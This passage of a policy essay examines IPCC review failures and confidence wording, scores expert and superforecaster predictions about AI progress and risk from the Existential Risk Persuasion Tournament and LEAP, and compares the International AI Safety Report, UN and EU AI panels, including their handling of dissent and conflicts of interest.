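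Because the IPCC keeps its review comments, the InterAcademy Council could reconstruct what happened. None of the six experts who read the passage in the first draft criticised it. In the second round, one reviewer spotted the contradiction and wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors left the text unchanged and noted, "Missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were expanding. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers and would consider them for the final version, but they did not correct the passage.

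The Indian government also objected when it saw the claim in the draft summary, calling it a "very drastic conclusion" and asking for a reference or a deletion. The authors cut the material from the summary, but the claim remained in the chapter.

Reviewers did find the error. The chapter on Asia received 1,553 comments, and at least three of them should have prompted someone to check the source. The council blamed the authors for not considering the comments carefully, and the review editors, who oversee the authors' replies, for not making them do so. Lead authors have the final say over their chapters, and the working group's leaders, who are responsible for the report, choose the review editors. Adding thousands of reviewers would not have changed who has the final say or who picks the review editors.

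Errors of this kind are more likely in volumes that rely less on journal articles. In the third assessment, journal articles made up 84% of the references in the volume on physical science, 59% in the one on impacts and 36% in the one on cutting emissions. Much of what governments want to know about impacts and costs appears only in reports by agencies, companies and campaign groups. IPCC rules already required authors to check such sources critically and label them, but the council found few labels in the 2007 volumes.

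### Claims too vague to be wrong

The council found a more widespread fault in how authors used the word "confidence". In 2007 the confidence scale was still numerical, and "high confidence" meant about an eight in ten chance of being correct. The working group on impacts gave these ratings to many statements that no observation could contradict. For example, it had very high confidence that nearly all European regions would be "negatively affected by some future impacts of climate change", but it didn't specify a date, an amount of warming or a threshold for what would count as a negative effect.

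Another statement, made with high confidence, was that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". This is almost impossible to refute, despite the precise figure, because "could" and "up to" also allow for a fall of 2%. The statement also rested on a small number of unpublished studies, yet readers remembered the 50%.

Vague claims also make a panel's record look better than it is. If a panel gives ten statements an 80% chance each, and eight of them are too vague to be proved wrong, it will look well calibrated even if the other two are wrong. The council recommended giving probabilities only to well-defined outcomes with enough evidence behind them, and requiring authors to explain how they arrived at each rating. It also recommended formal methods for collecting experts' probabilities. Studies had found that informal discussion aimed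 at consensus gives too little weight to extreme outcomes.

### What the IPCC changed

The review also found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its chair, other leaders or authors. Critics had questioned the chair, Rajendra Pachauri, about advising energy companies and sitting on their boards. The council did not investigate those claims. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on Review of Procedures* (2010) records Pachauri's answer that all the fees had gone to non-profit organisations and that a disclosure policy was necessary. The IPCC adopted one in 2011.

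At a session in Kampala that November, the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures for reviewing drafts and approving summaries. The rules now include a protocol for handling possible errors. Working group leaders must report on how they chose the authors, and regional chapters should bring in experts from outside the region when their contribution is essential. New guidance on uncertainty removed the odds from the confidence scale, so "high confidence" no longer means an eight in ten chance of being correct.

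The IPCC did not accept all of the council's suggestions, and it was more willing to add rules than to reduce authors' work or governments' power. The council had suggested that review editors pick out the most important criticisms, so that authors could answer those in detail and skip written replies to editorial remarks. Authors still reply in writing to every comment, and the number of comments has grown from 90,000 for the fourth assessment to 206,478 for the sixth. The council had also raised the option of approving summaries section by section, but governments still approve them line by line.

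### Too cautious or too alarming?

The glacier and African farming claims both exaggerated the danger. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency examined the 2007 volume on impacts and also found that the volume's summary emphasized negative effects more than the chapters did, an approach governments had agreed to.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) made the opposite charge in *Climate change prediction*, arguing that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and fear looking alarmist. Their evidence came mostly from physical climate science, where several changes had outpaced the IPCC's projections, though they acknowledged some overestimates.

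Some of the IPCC's projections are now old enough to check.

| Projection | Projected rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warming, 1990 report | 0.3°C per decade (range 0.2 to 0.5) | about 0.2°C per decade |
| Sea level rise, 1990 report | 6 cm per decade (range 3 to 10) | a little over 3 cm per decade |
| Sea level rise, 2001 and 2007 reports | about 2 cm per decade | 3.2 cm per decade, 1993 to 2011 |

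The first two projections were averages for a century of unchecked emissions growth, so they should be somewhat higher than the figures for the early decades. Even so, the IPCC's sea level projections were too high in 1990 and too low in the next decade, which is hard to explain by a constant bias towards caution or alarm. The last comparison comes from Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012), who found that the sea was rising 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate but warming closely matched its projections.

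The wider record on temperature is good. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of warming published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the IPCC's first four assessments. Ten were consistent with the warming that occurred. The number rose to 14 when the researchers corrected for the difference between assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on climate. The correction matters because climate scientists do not claim to forecast how much coal people will burn.

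The sea level case is the best support for Brysse and colleagues. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea because the available models could not estimate it. The IPCC disclosed this in the text, but a planner who saw only the range would have taken 59 centimetres as close to the worst case. When authors can agree only on the part of a risk they can calculate, the published range omits the part that worries them most.

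The evidence therefore supports each charge, but for different claims. The IPCC understated a physical change that its models could not yet represent, and it overstated impacts where the literature was thin and nobody checked the source. Its central projections of warming show no strong bias either way. These conclusions rest on only a few comparisons, and many of the IPCC's claims about impacts were too vague to test.

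### What carries over to AI

Line-by-line approval is the hardest part of the IPCC to transfer to an AI panel. It gives governments a sense of ownership, but it takes a long time and lets a few of them delay the rest. These delays are acceptable in climate science because a good measurement of sea level from 2020 is still useful in 2028. Evidence about AI models goes out of date much faster, so even a yearly publication such as the *International AI Safety Report* is probably partly out of date when it appears.

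Fixing the outline years ahead would also handicap an AI panel. The InterAcademy Council heard complaints that this practice kept new findings out of climate reports, and proposed a small executive committee that could adjust the scope between annual meetings. It also suggested releasing volumes at different times. An AI panel could update its chapter on model capabilities several times before it needed to revise its chapter on liability law.

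The IPCC's confidence scale needs some adapting for AI. It suits a field where knowledge accumulates, so that ten studies with the same result justify more confidence than two. But ten studies of an AI model that its developer has since replaced may be strong evidence about a system no longer in use. A confidence rating for AI should therefore state which models the evidence covers and how old that evidence is.

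Evidence owned by companies is a harder problem. The IPCC lets authors use unpublished material if they can justify it and if reviewers can see it on request. Many of the people the InterAcademy Council consulted thought that proprietary data should not be used in assessments. An AI panel that took that view would lose the results of safety tests that only developers can run. But if it accepted companies' summaries on trust, it would repeat the IPCC's mistake with the glacier claim, which went into the report without anyone properly checking its source.

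An AI panel could adapt the IPCC's rule as a middle course. IPCC reviewers already promise not to quote or circulate drafts, and the panel could ask a few of its own reviewers to read a company's test results on similar terms. If the company refused, the panel could still report the company's claim, but it would attribute the claim to the company and assign it low confidence because reviewers could inspect only limited evidence. This would give developers a reason to share their data, at least when the results were favorable.

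## How expert forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasts about AI can be proven wrong within months, whereas climate projections take decades to check. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected AI forecasts since 2022, first in a tournament and then through LEAP. Enough of its questions have resolved to show which way the forecasters tend to err.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

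From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The superforecasters had earned their title by predicting things like elections and gold prices a year or two ahead. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the project's four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

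1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and revised once more.

The participants wrote more than five million words, and the organisers paid cash prizes to those whose comments their teammates found most useful. Forecasters won't live to be paid for a correct forecast about 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers paid people for predicting what the other participants would answer. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the final medians.

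| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Months of argument had changed these numbers only a little. The AI experts began with a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters with 0.5%. The gap halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start.

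Even that shift may not have come from persuasion. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that news during the tournament could have reassured the experts. Dropouts could also have caused the shift. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the experts' median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

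Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they no longer expect to be embarrassed by how events turn out. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. But those participants may sincerely believe that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable. Some participants instead blamed the format, in which they debated through written comments with teammates they barely knew. One recalled usually waiting more than a week for feedback.

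In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. According to Karger, they expected the best such question to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about timing, as the concerned group put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%.

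### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them that September in a report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

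| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score.

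In an earlier contest, held from 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark results. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress there on tests such as MATH, with superforecasters furthest off. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated.

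The tournament's participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Participants also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on both questions.

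These differences roughly cancelled out across all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public, who typically scored about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast did much better than its individual members, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. Extending the current trend is therefore a serious alternative to consulting an expert panel, at least on questions that resolve within three years. However, many of the tournament's questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits both rules.

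The short-range scores did not show whose long-range views to trust, although people had hoped they would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Hadshar had described a different reason to favour the lower estimates of risk, which was that people who predicted other participants' answers well tended to give lower estimates. But superforecasters did better at this because they predicted one another well, and they are a small community whose members talk to one another a lot.

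### How LEAP works

LEAP opened in June 2025 as an ongoing version of this kind of exercise. It had 339 experts when the institute published its first results.

| Group | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 119 | Staff of think tanks, research groups and other organisations |
| Computer science | 76 | 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions, and other researchers |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
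| Economics | 68 | 54 professors, with 30 of the group at top-50 institutions |

The institute selected experts largely for their standing in their field, so the evidence in earlier sections on reputation and accuracy also applies to them. It added 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of them keen participants in its earlier studies, and weighted the public's answers to match the American population. The waves are nominally monthly, but the ninth closed in June 2026, a year after the panel launched.

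Members give probabilities or ranges and explain them in writing. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanation, which can considerably change how a median should be read. In the fifth wave, members estimated when AI would beat superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the institute's description of the superforecasters as the most "bullish" group. Many superforecasters had argued in their written reasons that the milestone would mean little, because the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024, many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, and so many AI systems take the test that one may eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions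 and so has a stake in this argument, but readers can check its quotations against the published reasons.

### Fields of expertise made little difference

LEAP's first three waves gave little support to economists' reputation for doubting AI or company employees' reputation for overselling it. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold.

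Differences within each field were much larger. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. (The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven such problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each.)

A convenor who recruits equal numbers of economists and computer scientists should therefore not expect that balance to change the panel's median forecast or make its errors more independent. Each field includes people who disagree about how fast AI will progress, and a convenor can find them by asking candidates for a few forecasts before appointing anyone. A panel that has to explain its answers still needs members from different fields, because a biologist and an economist may give the same probability but know different things.

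The result also bears on conflicts of interest, because if industry members forecast much the same as everyone else, removing them would barely change the median. But only 20 of the 76 worked at the five leading companies, too few to rule out a moderate bias. Benchmark forecasts are also a poor test of whether people would slant their answers about regulating their employer. And people who agree to answer questions about AI every month may be more alike than their professions as a whole, so economists with no special interest in AI might have answered differently.

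### Later waves on timelines and risks

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, returned to long-term questions. The median date for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Since the first wave, the superforecasters' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 had risen by 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale of technological importance, compared with 0.20 for the experts, and the gap between the groups had halved.

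In 2022, superforecasters were clearly more cautious about AI than experts were. In LEAP's first three waves, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of forecasts, and where they differed, superforecasters usually still expected less progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. People chosen for accuracy ought to change their minds after being wrong, and they seem to have done so, though nobody knows yet whether they have moved too far or not far enough.

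The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave, which covered harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, the median expert gave it an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the two expert medians gives roughly a 31% chance by that year.

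The panel also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Members answered twice, once assuming slow AI progress until 2030 and once assuming rapid progress.

| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2022 tournament used the same threshold for a catastrophe. Its superforecasters put the chance of one by 2100 at about 2%, close to LEAP's answer for slow progress, and its AI experts put it at 12%, close to LEAP's answer for rapid progress. LEAP's forecasters were different people, but the match suggests that the tournament's two groups may have disagreed about danger partly because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. That can't explain all of the disagreement, because the concerned and sceptical groups in the follow-up both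 expected powerful AI this century.

One question in the ninth wave nearly resolved just after the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters had given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. The institute was right to follow its written rule, but an official who had read only the headline forecast might reasonably have thought it had come true.

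### Scoring LEAP so far

Some of LEAP's forecasts already look too low. In late 2025 members forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader of the article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that earlier models had between them already solved three.

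The eighth wave used a measure from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR ranks software tasks by how long they take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

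Mathematics brought the biggest surprises. In 2025, 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2030. The 23% is a share of people, not a probability, so it has no Brier score. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated. The best score had been about 5% in July 2025. LEAP asked about FrontierMath as a whole, and Epoch's announcement covered only one tier, but a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems would probably solve most of the easier ones too. Most of the experts were therefore wrong, as saturation came about four years before the end of 2030.

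The median expert did better on the Millennium Prize problems, giving a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving one by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, that came out of work with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software that checks such proofs, certified it the next day. Claude's contribution was at least the substantial assistance the question required. A 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, while 81% gets 0.04 and 30% gets 0.49.

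These scores don't reflect how early the proof came. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, the chance that it happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, so a 60% chance over about 15 years is roughly 6% a year. A member who reasoned this way in 2025 would have put the chance of success by November 2026 at 7% or 8%. A member who expected AI to need more time before it could attempt such problems would have put it lower.

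### What a hit proves, and what a run of misses proves

The Riemann proof is only weak evidence about whether LEAP's experts are well calibrated. Suppose that events to which the panel gives a 60% chance either happen 60% of the time or, because the panel is far too cautious, happen 90% of the time. One such event is only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely to come true in the second case. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely beforehand should now give the second a 60% chance, up from 50%.

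Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. The tournament's superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks. If those forecasts were well calibrated and independent, all three surprises would occur together about once in 740 attempts. For the experts, the figure is about once in 43. But the three scores were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised them all. If the scores were perfectly correlated, the chance of all three surprises would equal the smallest of the three probabilities, which is 7.2% for the superforecasters and 21.4% for the experts. The true chance lies between these extremes for each group. The three results are therefore fairly good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI and rather weak evidence that the experts did, though Steinhardt's contest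 and the later misses on coding and FrontierMath strengthen the case.

Even then, LEAP's early results should be read with care, because a forecast that something will happen by a distant date can be proved right early but can't be proved wrong until that date passes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of ten events a 60% chance of happening by 2040. About six should happen. But anyone scoring the panel in 2026 can count only the events that have already happened, so the panel will look much too cautious. The questions about FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis both have this bias. Questions about the best score in a particular year don't, if they are scored after the year ends, so the tournament's benchmark results are better evidence of forecasting accuracy than the news about mathematics.

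### The heads of the AI companies

The people running AI companies forecast much faster progress than any of these groups. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. He also put the chance that AI would surpass all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. His forecast for 2025 was wrong. In April 2026 the best model on METR's measure could reliably do only software tasks that take an expert up to an hour and a half, while many people can complete a full day's work.

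In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That forecast has another year to run, and events in mathematics have made it look less far-fetched than most of LEAP's experts would have judged. But success in mathematics does not establish the rest of the forecast, because "almost all things" includes physical work. Nobody has said who will decide whether the forecast has come true.

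Amodei also suggested in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and in August 2025 Musk agreed with a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. LEAP's median expert instead expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by the earlier trend. None of these forecasts can be scored yet, but they show that the disagreement over jobs differs from the one over benchmarks, because a forecaster who correctly predicts what AI can do may still misjudge how employers will use it.

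### What economists disagree about

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated those two kinds of disagreement. They described three scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from a slow one, in which AI assists people capably, to a rapid one, in which it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants gave their own probability for each scenario, which avoided the wording error in LEAP's first wave. They then forecast the economy both overall and assuming the rapid scenario occurred. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026. The organisers recruited some of the economists from the Chicago panel.

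| Economists' forecasts for the United States | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, to 2050 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 58% | 55% |

On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%. So they expected large advances in AI but an economy close to its usual path. Their reasons were slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of power and chips. In the rapid scenario, they attributed about half of the fall in labour force participation, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. They were also very unsure, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 under rapid progress.

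Karger and colleagues then found that the experts' disagreement about the long run came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how quickly AI would progress. An invented example shows how both kinds of disagreement affect a forecast. Suppose three economists all expect growth of 2% without rapid progress. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects it to bring growth of 3.5%, so her overall forecast is 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.15%. The second agrees about its effect but thinks rapid progress is three times as likely, and forecasts 2.45%. The third agrees with the first that the chance is 10% but expects rapid progress to bring growth of 10%, and forecasts 2.8%. In this example, the disagreement about effects changes the forecast more than the disagreement about pace.

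That result limits what benchmark forecasting can settle, since two economists could watch AI solve every problem in FrontierMath and still disagree about growth as much as before. It also means that the most important forecasts may never be scored, because the figures for the rapid scenario can be checked only if rapid progress occurs.

The study improves on the Chicago panel's polls because its economists gave probabilities and ranges, which officials can use for planning and researchers can later check against outcomes. Most of the Chicago panel answered "uncertain" about AI and unemployment. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded the study and also supports work on catastrophic risks from AI. The economists' forecasts were mostly undramatic, so it would be hard to argue that the results favor such a funder.

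### How far ahead a panel can see

Most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within a year or two. The longest test is in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

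| Average Brier score, all horizons | Specialists in the topic | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists were clearly more accurate than the other forecasters. They also beat a rule that used the actual rate at which new nuclear powers emerged in each period, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting borders. Forecasts on both topics were less accurate the further ahead they looked, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders.

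This is real but limited evidence of foresight over 25 years. The 1988 group had 13 members, including four specialists, and the 1997 group had 34, including 11 specialists. All the nuclear events that occurred involved India, Pakistan or North Korea. Members had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose the topics because they change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

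AI changes quickly, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament were badly wrong about its capabilities within three years. No panel has yet been shown to predict them reliably over any period. LEAP's members, whose median forecast for AGI is 2050, are looking as far ahead as Tetlock's nuclear specialists did, on a subject where shorter forecasts have already been wrong. The tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

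## The AI assessment panels now at work

LEAP asks its members for numbers, but governments get most of their official advice on AI as prose, which three bodies now supply. The International AI Safety Report came out of a summit in Britain in 2023, and the United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The European Union's scientific panel, in place since June 2026, is the only one of the three with a formal role in enforcing a law.

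| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The UK chose the chair; countries and international bodies nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission |
| Who pays | The UK government, which commissioned it | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | The EU, which pays members for specific tasks |
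| How often it reports | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with briefs in between | No yearly report; advice and alerts as needed |
| How it records disagreement | In the text, as the writers see fit | As a "broad consensus", without individual positions | By vote, when members propose an alert |
| Access to unreleased models | None of its own | None of its own | Can ask for company documents; members may carry out official evaluations |

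### The International AI Safety Report

In 2023 the British government led 28 countries and the European Union in launching the report, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). It commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work. The UK government's procedural notice, *International AI Safety Report*, dates an interim version to May 2024, eight months before the first full edition. Between the first and second editions, the writers published short updates on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November. The longest gap between publications up to the second edition was about nine months.

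The countries' nominees advise Bengio, but the writers decide what goes in, so no government can hold up an edition the way a few have held up the IPCC's timetable. The drawback is that the writers also decide which disagreements to report. The UK government described the interim version as highlighting areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent", but readers aren't told how many advisers or reviewers objected to a finding.

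The project has shown that a panel can keep to a roughly yearly schedule with advisers from more than 30 countries. The quality of the panel's judgement is harder to measure, because its reports mostly summarise existing studies and few of their statements include the date and probability needed to calculate a Brier score.

### How the UN chose its panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call that autumn, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them. The Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote.

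Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. In March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Their remit excludes military uses of AI, so they cannot assess autonomous weapons.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finished a preliminary report within about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It had to finish before governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page gives the next deadline as the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

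### How the UN report words confidence and dissent

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the content of its preliminary report as "a broad consensus among its members" and says it expects no member to endorse every point. The panel uses no scale of confidence or likelihood like the IPCC's, and attaches no probabilities to words such as "may", "likely" and "reportedly". It warns, for example, that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both accept that sentence.

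The panel's forecasts are just as imprecise. In the medium term, it expects AI to progress towards "world models", which simulate how things in the world behave, and in the long term towards self-improving agents, but it gives no years for either. It also cites research in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If this continues, it concludes, AI agents will "soon" do work that takes programmers days or weeks. Going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks takes about 5.3 doublings, which is 21 months at the faster rate and 37 months at the slower one, and both could count as "soon".

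The members are clearer about what they don't know, listing seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and whether governance measures work. On biological weapons, they cite studies in which AI lowers the expertise needed to develop dangerous agents, but consider the extent of the risk "poorly understood". Officials can see from this which part of the problem has evidence and which part needs research.

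Tucker and colleagues object that the panel smoothed over its members' differences, although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The panel did smooth over those differences, but it reported some of the disagreement in the research. On jobs, it contrasts an American study, in which employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to others, with Danish data that show almost no effect. The economic forecasts it presents range from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply.

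Readers cannot tell from any of this how the 40 members' views differ. The omission matters most on loss of control, which AI researchers disagree about sharply. The panel states as its shared position that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more agency, and it presents no opposing view.

### The dispute over independence

According to the UN panel's FAQ, members must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The panel has not published any member's declaration, so the public has to trust whoever reviews them, and the FAQ does not identify a reviewer.

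The members' biographies reveal some of their commercial ties. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* identifies them as Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own language models. At least five other members run or helped to found smaller technology firms. At least ten of the 40 members therefore have a visible commercial tie, not counting shares, grants or consulting fees.

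Five company employees could rarely change the outcome of a 40-person vote, but in an agreed text, one of them could write a paragraph that nobody else on the panel knows enough to challenge. The panel does not credit chapters to individual members, so readers cannot check who wrote what. For instance, the report's passage on open-source AI lists Sberbank's GigaChat among the models that different regions have contributed. One name in a long list is not evidence of bias, but a published recusal rule would have settled whether Neznamov should have had a say in that passage.

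The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would limit the panel's main committee to experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Each working group could add up to three specialists with industry ties. This would keep some inside knowledge while making clear where it came from.

In September 2026 the argument moved from AI companies to their funders. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. How much a tie matters depends on what the donor stands to gain. A donor who owns shares in an AI company profits when its value rises, but one who once gave it a grant does not, and may now fund safety research because of doubts about the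 company. Itemised declarations of interests would let readers tell these cases apart. The UN does not appear to have published any since then, or a new policy on conflicts of interest.

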